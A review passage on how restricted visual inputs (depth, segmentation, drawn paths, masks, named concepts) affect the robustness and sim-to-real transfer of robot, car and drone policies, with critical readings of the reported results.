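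Perfect maps may contain information that the image lacks, so Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to predict the maps from the images. These predicted maps still improved driving in new areas. A policy with the same network design but no training on the maps needed about ten times as much driving data to match the policy with predicted maps. On the training routes, both policies succeeded at least 94% of the time. The image was available in every case, so the gain came from training the network to extract useful structure rather than from hiding other information in the image.

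The autoencoder in the navigation study is another control. It had the same design as the other encoders and learned from the same images, but was trained to reconstruct them. Its SPL of 0.58 was barely above that of policies trained from scratch, which stayed below 0.57, while the best encoder reached 0.76. Extra images and a small code were therefore not enough to match the best encoder. An autoencoder has to preserve wall colours to reconstruct them, whereas an encoder for surface normals can drop them. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* concludes more generally that the most compressive representations did not support the tasks well.

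A policy can fail to learn even from a very small input with no visual nuisance factors. In the arm experiments, one baseline received only the true positions of the joints, the goal and any object. *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations* reports settings in which this baseline learned nothing while the mid-level policy succeeded every time. The true positions were sufficient for the task, so the difference must lie in how easily the learning method could use each input.

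The comparison between DINOv2 and DINOSAUR* comes closest to isolating the effect of a narrower representation. Both use the same frozen image encoder, and replacing 196 patch vectors with 10 slots raised success by 21 points under new simulated textures and 19 under new lighting. But the slot layer also had extra training on photographs and carried information from one image to the next, which may also have helped. R3M and VC-1 used only one vector each and were among the weakest under every shift, though their different pretraining could also be responsible.

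Fully isolating the effect of hiding the image would require comparing two policies that receive the same features, only one of which also receives the image. Sax and colleagues compared policies given features with policies given images, and Zhou and colleagues compared policies given images with and without maps, so neither comparison isolates this effect.

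## Experiments with masks, paths and named concepts as input

A depth map covers the whole scene, whatever the robot's task. An encoder that also receives the instruction can pass on much less, such as a line showing where the gripper should go. In several recent systems, a large model pretrained on images and text turns the scene and instruction into a short description, and a smaller policy converts that description into motion. The large model was trained on far more varied images than robot datasets contain, so designers hope it can handle unfamiliar objects and wordings while the small policy's input stays similar to its training data.

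### From an instruction to a drawn path

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *HAMSTER*, used a path across the camera image as the description. One of their test instructions was to pick up "the sweet object" and put it in the red bowl. If the sweet object is a cupcake, the system works as follows:

1. The upper model receives one camera image and the instruction. It outputs a list such as (0.30, 0.62), close gripper, (0.45, 0.35), (0.70, 0.58), open gripper. The coordinates are fractions of the image's width and height.
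2. A program draws these points on the image as a coloured line, with circles where the gripper closes and opens.
3. The lower policy receives the marked image, a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera and the robot's own state. It gets the cupcake's height from the point cloud, grasps the cupcake and follows the line to the bowl.

The upper model runs only once or a few times per task, so it can be large and slow.

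HAMSTER's lower policy receives the whole image as well as the path, so the colour of the wall can still affect its actions. The path alone would be a very tight bottleneck, since five points with coordinates to two decimal places take about 70 bits. Li and colleagues did remove the instruction from the input to RVT-2, one of the two lower policies they tested, so the word "sweet" could affect its motion only through the path.

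Paths also allow more kinds of training data. They require only the gripper's position in each image, so the upper model can learn from simulations, other robots and, in principle, ordinary video. Li and colleagues trained it on about 320,000 simulated paths, 110,000 paths from existing robot recordings, 770,000 object-pointing exercises and 660,000 questions about images, none of which came from their test setting. They trained the lower policies on 320 demonstrations recorded in that setting.

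The simulated paths improved the upper model's paths on real images, according to human judges. The same simulated tasks did not help OpenVLA, a single-stage VLA, which averaged 0.54 on basic real tasks with that data and 0.58 without it.

On a real arm, HAMSTER scored higher than OpenVLA on three kinds of task, with partial credit included. Depending on the lower policy, it averaged 0.78 or 0.79 for picking and placing (OpenVLA averaged 0.46), 0.50 or 0.63 for pressing buttons (0.25), and 0.47 or 0.66 for knocking objects over (0.41). These scores are between 1.1 and 2.5 times OpenVLA's. The paper describes the overall gain as 50% in one place and more than twofold in another.

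The clearest results for each type of shift come from tests on Colosseum, the predecessor of *Colosseum V2*. Li and colleagues used it to compare 3D Diffuser Actor, the other lower-level policy, with and without paths as input.

| Change in the scene | Without path | With path | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 57% | 14 points |
| Texture of the handled object | 27% | 48% | 21 points |
| Colour of the light | 44% | 59% | 15 points |
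| Background texture | 34% | 48% | 14 points |
| Table texture | 23% | 35% | 12 points |
| Camera position | 35% | 39% | 4 points |
| Irrelevant objects | 39% | 41% | 2 points |

Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the policy attending to the path instead of irrelevant visual features, but the path raised success by 14 points even when the test conditions were unchanged. It made the policy better at the tasks but no more robust on average. Across all 14 changes tested, the policy retained an average of about 80% of its normal success without the path and 81% with it. When irrelevant objects were in the scene, it retained 72% with the path and 91% without it.

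A small test on the real arm gave more encouraging results for a change of camera viewpoint. OpenVLA completed none of ten trials after the change, down from three. HAMSTER with RVT-2 completed four, down from seven, when the path was drawn over the photograph, and nine, down from ten, when the path was a separate image. The overlaid path may have been harder for RVT-2 to interpret.

A 2D path leaves out some information the task needs. The same point on the image can lie above an object or behind it, and a line cannot specify force or wrist angle. A path drawn at the start also becomes outdated if someone moves the object. In the failure analysis, 72% of RVT-2's failures came from not following the path, compared with 10% for 3D Diffuser Actor, which mostly failed while executing the movement.

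### Hiding the rest of the image

*PEEK* (Zhang, Memmel and colleagues, 2025) adds a mask to the path. Its upper model outputs a second set of points, which mark the regions that matter. A program blacks out the image except for a square around each of these points, with sides 8% as long as the image's. Twenty squares therefore reveal at most 12.8% of the image. This restricts what the policy sees, but does not make it invariant to colours and lighting inside the squares, which remain visible.

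To produce training labels without human annotation, they tracked a grid of points through robot videos and kept those that moved by at least 5% of the image's size. These points lie mostly on the robot and the objects it handles. They also kept the points' final positions, so that the mask reveals where an object should go. But an obstacle that the arm must avoid doesn't move, so these labels don't train the upper model to reveal it.

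On a simulated task of stacking cubes, Zhang and colleagues tested each part separately:

| Added to the policy's input | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.5% |
| Path | 52.8% |
| Mask | 65.6% |
| Path and mask | 73.6% |

Adding the mask to the path raised success by 20.8 points, while adding the path to the mask raised it by 8.0 points. The paper's text swaps these two figures. Each scene had three cubes, and the mask hid the one the instruction did not mention. Some of the mask's benefit therefore came from identifying the relevant cubes rather than from removing a nuisance factor.

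Tests on a real arm show more about robustness, because the policies were trained only in simulation. All four policies below use 3D Diffuser Actor. One adds HAMSTER's path, and another adds ARRO, which makes masks with a general object detector. The figures are partial-credit scores averaged over tasks, with five trials per task.

| Scene | Neither | HAMSTER path | ARRO mask | PEEK path and mask |
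|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 79% | 40% | 84% |
| Cluttered | 0% | 0% | 20% | 78% |
| New objects or concepts | 7% | 34% | 25% | 73% |

The path was nearly as good as PEEK in basic scenes and useless in clutter, which fits the path's small gain with irrelevant objects in Colosseum. The comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect, because PEEK also has a different upper model and updates its output during the task. ARRO's detector often left irrelevant objects visible, and its low scores show that a mask helps only if it hides the right things.

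Partial credit is a safer measure of the paper's results than the success rate. The reported success rates in clutter are identical to the partial-credit scores and include values such as 70%, which are impossible with five trials. The headline 41.4-fold improvement also means little, because the policy without help fully succeeded in only one of 55 trials.

Two other policies, trained on real demonstrations from a different robot arm, scored higher before clutter was added. Clutter reduced ACT's average score from 33% to 3% without PEEK and from 65% to 58% with it. The score of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 47% to 33% without PEEK and from 77% to 73% with it. Each score comes from 15 trials, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain, but both policies lost less with PEEK, which hid most of the image.

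The mask makes the policy depend on recent output from the upper model. PEEK updates the path and mask every 25 or 32 steps, and each update takes four to six seconds. If the cup moves out of its square between updates, it is blacked out in the policy's input. Such a mask could therefore worsen the losses that moving targets caused in LIBERO-MAX.

### Guiding attention without hiding anything

A mask can also be used only during training. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained a small network to mark the robot and the relevant objects in each image. While a pretrained policy learned a new task, they penalised it for attending to other regions:

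penalty = sum over image patches of (attention share − mask share)²

Suppose an image has four patches, two of them relevant, and the policy attends equally to all four. The target attention shares are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so each share is off by 0.25 and the penalty is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The penalty falls to zero when the policy divides its attention equally between the two relevant patches. When the penalty conflicted with learning the right actions, the researchers removed the conflicting part of its effect. Training became unstable without that step.

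Once trained, the policy receives the full image and the mask network no longer runs, so the method is not an input bottleneck. The policy still became much more robust to clutter. Sun and colleagues trained π0.5 on eight simulated tasks and then added three to five irrelevant objects to each scene. Average success fell from 83% to 41% after ordinary training and from 88% to 71% after training with the penalty. All three other pretrained models they tested also did better in clutter with the penalty.

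On a real arm, success fell when the scene changed, from 60% to 27% after ordinary training and from 69% to 53% after training with the penalty. Each figure comes from 150 trials. The changes included unused furniture parts, stray socks and an open cabinet door that had always been closed in training. Neither set of tests changed the lighting or moved the camera.

These results weaken the case that part of a policy's input must be removed to make it robust to clutter. Sun and colleagues did not include the most useful control, a policy that received the masked image from the same mask network. Guidance during training avoids PEEK's problem with outdated masks, but people had to mark the relevant regions in a few frames of each recording, and software extended the marks to the rest. The recordings included scenes from the researchers' own laboratory and simulated tasks from the same collection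 as the tests, so the mask network may have had an advantage there.

### Plans in words, points or pictures

HAMSTER and PEEK describe the task with points, but an upper model could also write sentences or generate a picture of the goal. *VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using the same family of networks and the same demonstrations. The language plan contained subtasks, reasons and object positions as text. The visual plan marked object locations, places to grasp and the gripper's path. The image plan was a prediction of the camera view a few steps ahead.

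Experiments on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten multi-step tasks, compared three planning arrangements. A two-stage model passed its plan to a separate policy. One single-stage model produced a plan and used it to choose the action. Another learned to produce plans during training but generated none when run. A model without planning succeeded 66.0% of the time.

| Plan | Two-stage model | One model, plans before acting | One model, plans only in training |
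|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 63.5% | 60.5% | 68.0% |
| Visual | 69.0% | 52.5% | 71.0% |
| Image | 71.7% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| All three | 74.2% | 50.7% | 71.7% |

In the two-stage model, visual and image plans outperformed language plans. The image plan was also by far the fastest to produce, taking 0.09 seconds against 1.92 for the language plan. Each performance score is the average of a model's three best saved versions, so all the scores are somewhat inflated, and differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

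The last column matters most for the question of bottlenecks. With any single type of plan, learning to produce plans was at least as good as passing them to a separate policy. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the network learns while predicting plans, rather than from giving the policy a simpler input. The two-stage policy in VLA-OS also receives the raw images. Gao and colleagues argue that this is why it could recover from small errors in a plan, while the model that planned before acting could not. A policy that received only the plan could not notice such errors.

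Plans gave almost no protection when many conditions changed together. On Colosseum, the model without plans fell from 34.4% in normal scenes to 6.1% with all the changes applied. With plans, the single-stage model reached 6.2% and the two-stage model 7.4%. A lead of about one point has little practical value at this level, although the paper ranks the two-stage design first for generalisation.

### Concepts that a person can read

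In a concept bottleneck, the encoder produces named quantities, such as the height of a ball, and the policy receives only these. The 13 numbers in *DeepDriving* were an early example. Named inputs offer a different route to robustness, because a person can see which quantities the policy depends on and remove them.

Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a concept-based agent on the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball, so in training the paddle's height is almost as good a guide to the ball's height as the ball itself. The agent's rules showed that it was following the opponent's paddle rather than the ball.

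Agents trained on pixels had the same weakness. They did much worse when the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, even though the ball was still visible. The researchers also removed the opponent from the concept-based agent's inputs and retrained the agent. The retrained agent had to use the ball, and it still played well when the opponent was hidden.

Reducing the input to a few numbers did not remove this shortcut, and a penalty on bits would not reliably have removed it either, as in the example of the coloured background. Correcting it required a person who knew that the ball, not the opponent's paddle, causes the point.

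It also required a suitable list of concepts and software that could find them on the screen. This is easy in Pong, which has three moving objects. A robot in a kitchen would need a detector for every concept on its list, usually trained on labelled images, and the policy would not receive any details the list left out. For example, object positions are enough to return a ball in Pong, but not to grasp a mug by its handle.

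### Separate signals for where and what

More recent work still uses named concepts but also lets the policy see some of the remaining detail. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) splits each instruction into a skill, such as "rotate 90°", and an object, such as "banana", and gives the two to its policy, w²VLA, as separate signals.

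For the object, a frozen encoder compares the name with each image patch and produces a map of where the object is likely to be. The map gives each patch a share proportional to

exp(similarity / 0.05)

A patch with a similarity of 0.30 therefore gets about 7.4 times the share of a patch with 0.20. The policy combines this "where" signal with the robot's recent positions, then adds the "what" signal for the skill. It also receives ordinary visual features, but training hides them completely half the time, so the policy cannot depend on them alone.

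The main experiment contained a shortcut as strong as the one in Pong. In one scenario, a robot saw 16 demonstrations of rotating a carrot and 16 of moving a banana back by 5 centimetres, so the object always predicted the skill. The researchers then asked the robot to rotate the banana. Over four such scenarios, w²VLA scored 91.7% on the new combinations, compared with 38.2% for π0.5 and 30.6% for OTTER, another policy with a frozen encoder. All three scored above 93% on the original combinations. On the new ones, π0.5 and OTTER usually found the correct object and then did the wrong thing with it. Touching the correct object earned one of the three available points, so this behaviour would score about 33%, which is close to their results.

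Tests on one scenario show how much the restriction contributed:

| Policy's visual input | Original combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Location map only | 66.7% | 52.8% |
| Map and visual features, never hidden | 100% | 58.3% |
| Map and visual features, hidden half the time | 100% | 94.4% |

The policy that received only the map had the strictest bottleneck and was too imprecise to do either job well. Adding visual features restored its precision, but also restored the shortcut of choosing the skill from the object's appearance. Hiding the features intermittently let the policy use their detail without depending on them. The order of the signals mattered as much. When the policy received "what" before "where", it scored 55.6% on new combinations even with the features hidden half the time.

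Tsagkas and colleagues also tested w²VLA on LIBERO-Plus after training it on the 40 standard LIBERO tasks. In this table, OTTER uses the same type of frozen encoder as w²VLA and has a similar number of trained parameters, whereas π0.5 is far larger and had extensive robot pretraining.

| Change | w²VLA | OTTER | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 77.2% | 96.9% |
| Sensor noise | 88.1% | 60.4% | 86.7% |
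| Background | 87.5% | 68.6% | 95.2% |
| Lighting | 87.0% | 70.8% | 96.1% |
| Instruction | 88.6% | 20.6% | 86.5% |
| Object layout | 67.3% | 52.3% | 86.0% |
| Robot's starting pose | 59.9% | 47.6% | 76.6% |
| Camera position | 9.8% | 49.1% | 72.0% |
| All changes | 69.7% | 51.4% | 84.6% |

The first few rows seem to show the invariance that a restricted input is supposed to provide, but w²VLA was given the true object locations from the simulator, which a real robot would not have. The researchers supplied them because the model's own location maps failed on LIBERO's simple graphics. In an audit of ten tasks, the maps' highest point missed the target in all 3,775 steps. The researchers describe the results as an upper bound. Noise and lighting cannot corrupt the simulator's locations, so the small losses under these changes are weak evidence of how well a real encoder would cope. Rewording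 had no effect because the planner had already converted each instruction into the same skill and object names.

Because the map used the objects' true locations, the failures cannot be explained by marking the wrong place. The policy had learned to associate each position in the image with a particular arm movement, and that association no longer held after the camera moved. Success fell much less for OTTER, which has no explicit map. When the objects moved, the map showed their new positions correctly, but the map-based policy's success fell by 21 points. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute this loss to the policy's limited ability to adapt its movements to unfamiliar layouts.

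## Trials on drones, cars and robots trained in simulation

A policy on a physical machine depends on whatever its own sensors and encoder produce, unlike w²VLA on LIBERO-Plus. Zero-shot transfer, in which engineers train a policy in simulation and run it on the machine without further training, is therefore a demanding test of a representation.

### What a transfer trial can show

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the mismatch between simulation and reality into four parts: dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. On a drone, for example, the battery voltage drops under load, the camera image blurs, the motors respond late and messages between components go missing. Simulators often simplify or omit such effects. The survey separates this reality gap, which is a difference between two environments, from the performance gap of a particular policy:

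performance gap = |return in simulation − return in reality|

A policy can perform almost as well on a robot as in simulation even when the reality gap is large, so a successful transfer has several possible explanations. Suppose a policy that acts on depth maps completes 90% of its runs in simulation and 85% on the robot. The depth maps may have hidden the change in appearance, but the low-level controller may also have compensated for the change in physics, or the test site may have been easy. Testing a second policy that uses colour images on the same robot at the same site would rule out most of these alternatives. If the second policy failed, however, the cause could still be too little variation in its training images.

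### Road segmentation on a small truck

Müller, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, restricted both the input and the output of a driving policy. Their system has three stages:

1. A segmentation network labels each pixel of the camera image as road or not road.
2. The policy receives this map and a command for the next junction (left, straight or right). It outputs the directions of two waypoints, 5 and 20 metres ahead.
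3. A simple controller turns the waypoints into steering and throttle.

The map has 200 by 88 pixels of one bit each, so it holds at most 17,600 bits, compared with 422,400 for a colour image of that size. Because the policy outputs waypoints, it does not have to account for the vehicle's physics, such as the extra throttle a heavier truck needs to reach the same point.

The policy learned from 28 hours of driving in one simulated town in clear weather. During training it received the segmentation network's output, including its errors, instead of the simulator's perfect labels.

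In simulation, Müller and colleagues varied the input and output separately, with 25 trials per condition. In an unfamiliar town, policies that turned images into waypoints succeeded about twice as often as those that turned images into steering and throttle. Neither kind completed any trials when the weather became cloudy and wet. The image-to-waypoint policy completed some after training in 12 other kinds of weather. The policy with both segmentation and waypoints did even better in the new weather, in both towns. The policy with segmentation but no waypoints was weak overall, so the restricted input explains only part of the success.

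The physical vehicle, a one-fifth-scale truck, had to follow a road for 10 to 50 metres from 11 starting points, in two parts of the world and in varied weather. The best image policy succeeded in 3 of 11 trials (27%). The segmentation policy with the same kind of output succeeded in 9 (82%) without data augmentation and in all 11 with it. If two policies were equally good, a gap as wide as 3 against 9 would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

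The augmented policy then drove three urban routes totalling 2.8 kilometres. It missed 4 of 23 turns at the first attempt and made all of them at the second. It recovered from ten minor errors, such as scraping the kerb, and needed rescuing once, when two wheels mounted the kerb and the truck got stuck.

Much of the success came from training the segmentation network on Cityscapes, a public collection of labelled street photographs. Müller and colleagues scored several networks by how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones. A network trained on simulated images scored 97.5% in simulation but only 56.7% on photographs from a real urban area, while the Cityscapes network scored 92.2% in simulation and 87.4% on the real photographs. The image policies had no comparable exposure to real streets, so the policies compared in the truck trials differed in both their input and the amount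 of visual experience behind them.

Müller and colleagues also note that the segmentation omits lane markings, traffic signs, the state of traffic lights, and moving obstacles such as other vehicles. They suggest adding these to the segmentation or as separate inputs. None of them mattered in training, because the simulated town had no traffic or pedestrians. On the segmentation map, a parked van and a van pulling out would both appear as a patch that is not road.

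### Feature tracks for acrobatic flight

A representation can also come from a fixed algorithm, which needs no training images. The drone policy of Kaufmann and colleagues receives 40 feature tracks per selected camera frame from a standard corner detector and tracker. Five numbers describe each track: the point's position in the image, its movement since the previous selected frame, and the number of selected frames over which it has been tracked. The policy also receives the planned manoeuvre and processed inertial measurements, which give the drone's velocity, orientation and rate of rotation.

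To test the visual input, the researchers trained a second network that differed only in its camera branch, which took raw images. Both networks learned the Matty Flip, a backwards loop that begins with a half turn, against a single simulated background. They then replaced the background with randomly chosen photographs and ran each policy ten times per condition.

| Visual input | Training background | First new background | Second new background |
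|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 80% success, 90 cm average error | 0% | 0% |
| Feature tracks | 100% success, 53 cm | 100%, 58 cm | 100%, 61 cm |

This comparison isolates the effect of the visual input better than the truck trials do, because the physics and sensors stayed the same. But the image policy's training never varied the backgrounds, so it did not teach the policy to ignore them.

Both policies also received inertial measurements. A version with no visual input completed the Matty Flip in all 20 simulated runs, and a new background cannot affect a policy that doesn't use the camera. Training without the camera would therefore have been safer than training with raw images. The result is strong evidence that an unnecessary raw input can ruin a policy, but it does little to show that this manoeuvre needs a visual representation.

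The real drone flights support the same interpretation. Kaufmann and colleagues flew three manoeuvres ten times each with each policy, without fine-tuning. The policy with feature tracks completed all 30 flights, and the policy without vision completed 29, failing one barrel roll. They did not test the image policy in these trials.

Vision helped more in long sequences, where errors in the inertial estimates accumulate. When the simulated drone flew six manoeuvres in a row, it succeeded in 95% of runs with feature tracks and 85% without, a difference of two runs in 20. The real drone also performed repeated loops better when it used both visual and inertial input.

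The simulated success rates do not show how closely the drone followed its intended path, because a run counted as successful if the drone hit nothing. A policy that used no sensors and only replayed the planned movements was counted as successful in 85% of barrel rolls, although it strayed from the path by an average of 4.85 metres.

### Fast flight on stereo depth

In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) trained a drone policy in simulation to avoid obstacles using depth maps. They computed these maps from the rendered views of two cameras rather than taking perfect depth from the simulator. A stereo-matching algorithm found the same point in both images and calculated its distance from how far it shifted between them. The depth camera on the real drone works on similar principles, so the simulated and real maps had holes and noise of the same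 kind.

The policy imitated a planner given the exact shape of the surroundings. It was trained among simple objects such as schematic trees, cylinders and cubes, then flew in forests, snowy mountains, a hangar and ruins. A flight counted as a success if the drone came within 5 metres of the goal without crashing.

| Real environment | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forest and snow | 3 and 5 m/s | No crashes |
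| Forest and snow | 7 m/s | 8 of 10 flights succeeded |
| Forest and snow | 10 m/s | 60% succeeded |
| Buildings, ruins and other structures | 3 to 7 m/s | No crashes in 19 flights |
| Gap of about 0.8 m in a hangar | 3 and 5 m/s | No crashes in 6 flights |

The policy also succeeded 60% of the time at 10 m/s in a simulated forest. The two forests differed, but the equal success rates suggest that the speed itself caused many of the failures. The planner that supplied the demonstrations often failed at that speed too. Loquercio and colleagues attribute part of the loss to aerodynamics, motor delays and falling battery voltage, which a better depth map would not correct.

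A controlled test in simulation shows that using depth as input does not by itself make a system robust. A drone had to dodge a pole, first with perfect depth and then with stereo depth, ten times at each speed. With stereo depth, the learned policy's success rate fell by 10 percentage points (one run) at 10 m/s and did not fall at lower speeds. A conventional system that builds a map before planning received the same stereo depth and failed every run at 5 m/s and above, because it needed two or three observations to distinguish an obstacle from noise. The learned policy had trained on stereo errors and could react to a single image.

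The forest flights were not compared with a policy trained on colour images, so they do not show how much depth contributed. The same research group also achieved transfer without depth. Scaramuzza and Kaufmann (2023), in *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight*, describe a racing drone whose network located the next gate in camera images after training only in simulation, with randomised lighting, gate shapes, floor textures and backgrounds. They caution that any of their policies would need retraining or adaptation to work with a different sensor arrangement or drone.

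### Depth and walkable ground

Ai and colleagues compared several inputs on one machine, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot. Their policy chose whether to turn left, turn right or go forward, so the trials tested vision much more than the physics of walking. It received a depth map and a navigability map, which sorts the scene into obstacles, free space, and regions that are ambiguous or irrelevant. Frozen networks produced both maps from a colour image. The policies learned by imitation in 72 simulated indoor spaces.

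| Policy's input | New simulated rooms | Laboratory | Corridor | Pavement | Grassland | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 72% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| Colour images restyled to look simulated | 68% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| Four mid-level features | 76% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Depth only | 72% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Depth and navigability | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 90% |

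All five policies did about equally well in simulation, so testing them there would not have revealed their real-world differences. The real-world rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests five trials per place. A 20-point gap in one place may therefore come from a single trial, but the overall difference between 15% and 90% is too large to be luck.

The depth-only policy did worst on the pavement, where the edge of the path is flat and only its surface distinguishes it. The navigability-only policy succeeded in every pavement trial but in only 20% of those on grass, where the robot had to judge its distance from trees. The paper's text gives these last two figures for the depth-only policy, but its table and explanation both fit the navigability-only policy.

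Ai and colleagues trained another policy on depth and the full list of object classes, without merging them into the navigability map. Its success rate ranged from 20% to 40%, while the policy with merged labels never fell below 80%. Both used the same depth and segmentation networks, so extra pretraining cannot explain the difference. A policy trained indoors has never received the label "tree", but merging replaces it with "obstacle", which the policy has received many times. Merging requires people to decide in advance which surfaces the robot can cross.

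### Stereo images without a depth map

Newer systems can use geometric information without producing a depth map. *Stereo-Planner* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes an encoder from Depth Anything 3, a large pretrained model that estimates geometry from images, and discards the part that outputs depth. A small network turns the encoder's internal features into a flight path. Each image patch is still represented by 384 numbers, so the bottleneck is loose.

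They trained the planner among random obstacles with little texture, then tested it in two simulated scenes that looked very different. Each result below comes from 100 flights at a commanded speed of 8 m/s.

| Planner | Forest | Industrial site |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo-Planner | 95% | 95% |
| Stereo-Planner, greyscale images | 94% | 95% |
| With a frozen DINOv2 encoder instead | 5% | 62% |
| With no pretraining | 2% | 27% |
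| YOPO V2, a learned planner with perfect depth maps | 97% | 93% |
| Ego-Planner V2, a mapping planner with perfect depth maps | 71% | 79% |

DINOv2 also learned from a large image collection, so pretraining on images was not enough here. Shen and colleagues argue that DINOv2 mainly encodes texture and meaning, while the Depth Anything encoder encodes geometry. The Depth Anything encoder had also learned to relate several views of a scene, which may matter as much for a stereo camera.

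YOPO V2 shows that depth maps work just as well when they are perfect. Depth estimated from the images worked less well. A small version of Depth Anything 3 made errors large enough to hurt performance even at 4 m/s. A large version was more accurate but raised the total processing time to 76 milliseconds, during which a drone at 8 m/s travels 61 centimetres. Stereo-Planner takes 19.5 milliseconds on the same computer, during which the drone travels 16 centimetres. Producing an explicit representation can thus delay the policy as well as lose information.

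The encoder's features lose absolute scale, because a small gap nearby can look like a large gap far away. Shen and colleagues restore scale by giving the planner the distance between the two cameras and varying that distance artificially in training. Without this variation, success fell to 84% in the forest and 88% at the industrial site.

In zero-shot flights, a real 420-gram drone reached 7.1 m/s in a car park and 5.5 m/s in a forest, where it used greyscale infrared images. Shen and colleagues report speeds and flight paths for these flights but no success rates, and they did not fly a rival planner for comparison. The 2% and 27% therefore measure transfer between simulated scenes, and the real flights show only that transfer to a real drone is possible.

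### Recent trials with geometry and with colour images

Other recent robots also use geometric input. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) describes a policy for robot arms that receives a geometric description of the scene. It succeeded in 21 of 24 real trials (95% confidence interval about 68% to 97%), with layouts substantially different from those in simulation, and recovered from a missed grasp in two of the trials. The researchers call the trials a feasibility study. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that climbed real stairs using a depth camera after less than two hours of training in simulation, but gives no success rate for this demonstration.

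Policies that use colour images can now transfer from simulation to real robots too, which the image policies of 2018 and 2020 rarely did. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors in a photorealistic simulator with heavily randomised appearance and physics. Using colour cameras and no real training data, the robot opened various real doors up to 31.7% faster than people controlling it remotely.

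Smaller efforts have had less success. In ten trials reported in *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), a wheeled robot with a colour camera reached its goal 60% of the time indoors and 40% outdoors. The researchers attribute most failures to obstacles unlike any in training, such as a small square kerb. Removing colour from the input would not have been enough to prevent these failures, because the layout had changed.

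Researchers can also make simulated images more realistic before training. *RoboRender* (2026) uses a video model to turn simulated depth videos into photorealistic colour ones. Policies trained on the result succeeded 7.1 times as often on real robots as policies trained on the simulator's own images, and 3.6 times as often as policies trained with randomised appearance. The depth maps are used to generate the training images, while the policy itself receives ordinary colour images.

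*FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines varied images with a pretrained encoder. A humanoid robot walks to an object and picks it up, using colour cameras on its head and wrist. Its policy was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, in more than 150,000 simulated scenes with random textures, lighting and camera properties. It succeeded 73.3% of the time in unfamiliar real scenes.

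Part of that success may come from the robot's control system. The policy issues 15 commands, such as walking speed and arm position, instead of 29 joint torques, and the same pretrained controller handles balance in simulation and on the robot. This setup, like the waypoints on Müller and colleagues' truck, means the policy doesn't have to handle much of the physics.

FetchMan's image encoder is a frozen DINOv3, from the same family as the DINOv2 encoder that scored 5% in Shen and colleagues' forest. The robots and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the training also differed. Shen and colleagues' policy learned in a single kind of scene with little texture, while FetchMan's learned in scenes with randomised surfaces and lighting. A policy with a frozen encoder may therefore need to train in varied scenes to learn which of the encoder's features to ignore.

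## Moved cameras, failing sensors and perception errors

A policy that receives only an encoder's output will act on any errors the encoder makes in new conditions. If the encoder estimates that a coffee machine is 3 centimetres to the left of its true position, the policy will move the arm to the wrong place. A policy that also receives the image might still find the machine.

### From encoder error to action error

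For a Lipschitz policy, whose action changes by at most K times the change in its input, there is a simple limit on the damage to a single action:

error in action ≤ K × error in representation

Suppose the arm moves towards the machine at 2 cm/s for every centimetre still to go, so K is 2 per second. A 3 cm error in the machine's estimated position then changes the commanded velocity by 6 cm/s. If K were 0.5 per second, the change would be only 1.5 cm/s, but the arm would still stop 3 cm from the machine and would take longer to get there. A less sensitive policy therefore makes smaller errors at each step but doesn't necessarily end up closer to the target.

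The bound also depends only on the size of the error, not its direction. A 3 cm error along a long drawer handle may be harmless, while the same error across the handle makes the gripper miss.

*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for a VLA whose camera has moved, but it measures the error from the average of all training features, not from the features the old camera would have produced for the same scene. This matters for the paper's next theorem, that rescaling and shifting the features can restore the policy. Multiplying every feature by zero and adding the training average would satisfy that theorem perfectly, yet the policy would then receive the same input whatever the camera showed, so the paper's experiments are more informative than the theorem.

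### Correcting the features after a camera moves

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a moved camera causes failures in the image encoder or in the part of the model that plans actions. They took π0.5, froze everything except a small correction on the visual side, and trained that correction on one demonstration per task from the new camera position. The simplest correction was

new feature = (1 + γ) × feature + β

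with one γ and one β for each of 2,048 features, the same for every image. A larger correction changed the encoder's own layers, adding the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. For comparison, they also adapted the whole model in this way.

| What they adapted | Trained parameters | Success from new camera positions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 48.5% |
| Scale and shift of the features | about 4,000 | 87.1% |
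| Image encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8% |
| Whole model | 467 million | 90.3% |

Adapting only 4,000 numbers recovered most of the lost performance, so the policy must have kept its ability to do the tasks. But this doesn't show that the encoder alone caused the drop, because the experiment lacks a control that adapts only the action-planning part and leaves the encoder frozen. If that control did equally well, the problem would be a mismatch between the two parts that adapting either one could correct.

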